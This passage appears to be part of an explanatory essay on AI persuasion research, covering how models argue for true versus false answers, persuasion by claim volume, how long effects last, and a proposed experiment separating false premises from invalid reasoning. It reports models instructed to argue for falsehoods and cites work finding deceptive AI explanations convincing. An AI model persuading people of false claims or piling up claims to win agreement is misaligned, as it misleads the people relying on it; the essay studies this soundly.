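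Models gained little from arguing for the truth when listeners were unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* pools all four experiments and estimates that models were only 1 percentage point more successful with true claims than with false ones when the listener was 50% confident in the opposite answer, but 17 points more successful when the listener was 90% confident. Confidence increased people's resistance much less when they were wrong than when they were right.

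Among students who never learned the correct answers, false statements made without arguments changed slightly more minds than true ones on the first four questions (32% versus 25%). In conversation, the model changed 81% of minds when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The true answers were no more plausible on their own, which suggests that their advantage in conversation came from the arguments.

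Some false answers were hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the researchers told a model to argue for day 5, it gave up that position in 54% of conversations. Truth has a large advantage here because a listener can check the answer completely without trusting the model, as with the multiplication in reply B.

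People who are persuaded of a correct answer may have been persuaded by an unsound argument. Human persuaders arguing for a correct answer made false statements in 35% of their conversations. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". GPT-5 made false statements in fewer than 5% of such conversations, often when discussing whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. It repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 mm, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm.

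On political questions, the number of claims seems to matter more than their truth. Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with champion debaters and other people, and found that the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The data fit three explanations. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include a point that appeals to the listener. Listeners might also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and hardly assess the claims themselves.

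Most of the effect also wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later and found that the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. True beliefs might last longer than false ones, because people have more chances to come across evidence for them. Costello and colleagues couldn't test this, since they corrected the false beliefs immediately.

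### How could an experiment separate premises from reasoning?

When researchers tell a model to argue for a falsehood, it may invent facts, reason badly or both. A participant who accepts the argument might have trusted the invented facts or missed the bad reasoning. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) provides some evidence that people notice bad reasoning. It reports that people found a model's deceptive explanations less credible when the explanations were logically invalid.

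A better experiment would change the premises and the reasoning separately. Suppose that electricity costs four times as much as gas per unit of energy, and that a certain heat pump really delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. A gas boiler delivers at most about one unit of heat for each unit of gas, so the pump costs more to run. Researchers could show people either of these arguments:

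- Electricity costs four times as much as gas, but this pump delivers five units of heat for each unit of electricity, so it is cheaper to run than a gas boiler.
- Electricity costs four times as much as gas, but this pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so it is cheaper to run than a gas boiler.

The "five" version is a valid argument with a false premise. The premises of the "three" version are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the pump would have to deliver more than four units. If people reject the "three" version and accept the "five" version, they are checking the reasoning and taking the figure on trust. If they accept both, they are probably checking neither. The researchers would also need a sound argument about a better pump to identify people who reject everything a model writes.

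They could then add a label telling some people that the manufacturer's chatbot wrote the argument and others that an independent laboratory did. The label should affect how many people accept the "five" version, since readers have to decide whether to believe the figure. It shouldn't affect anyone who has noticed that the "three" version fails.

Finally, some people could read the sound argument together with test results that confirm its figures. The label should then stop mattering to them. If they confirmed the figures and followed the arithmetic but still doubted the conclusion because a chatbot wrote the argument, they would be committing the genetic fallacy.
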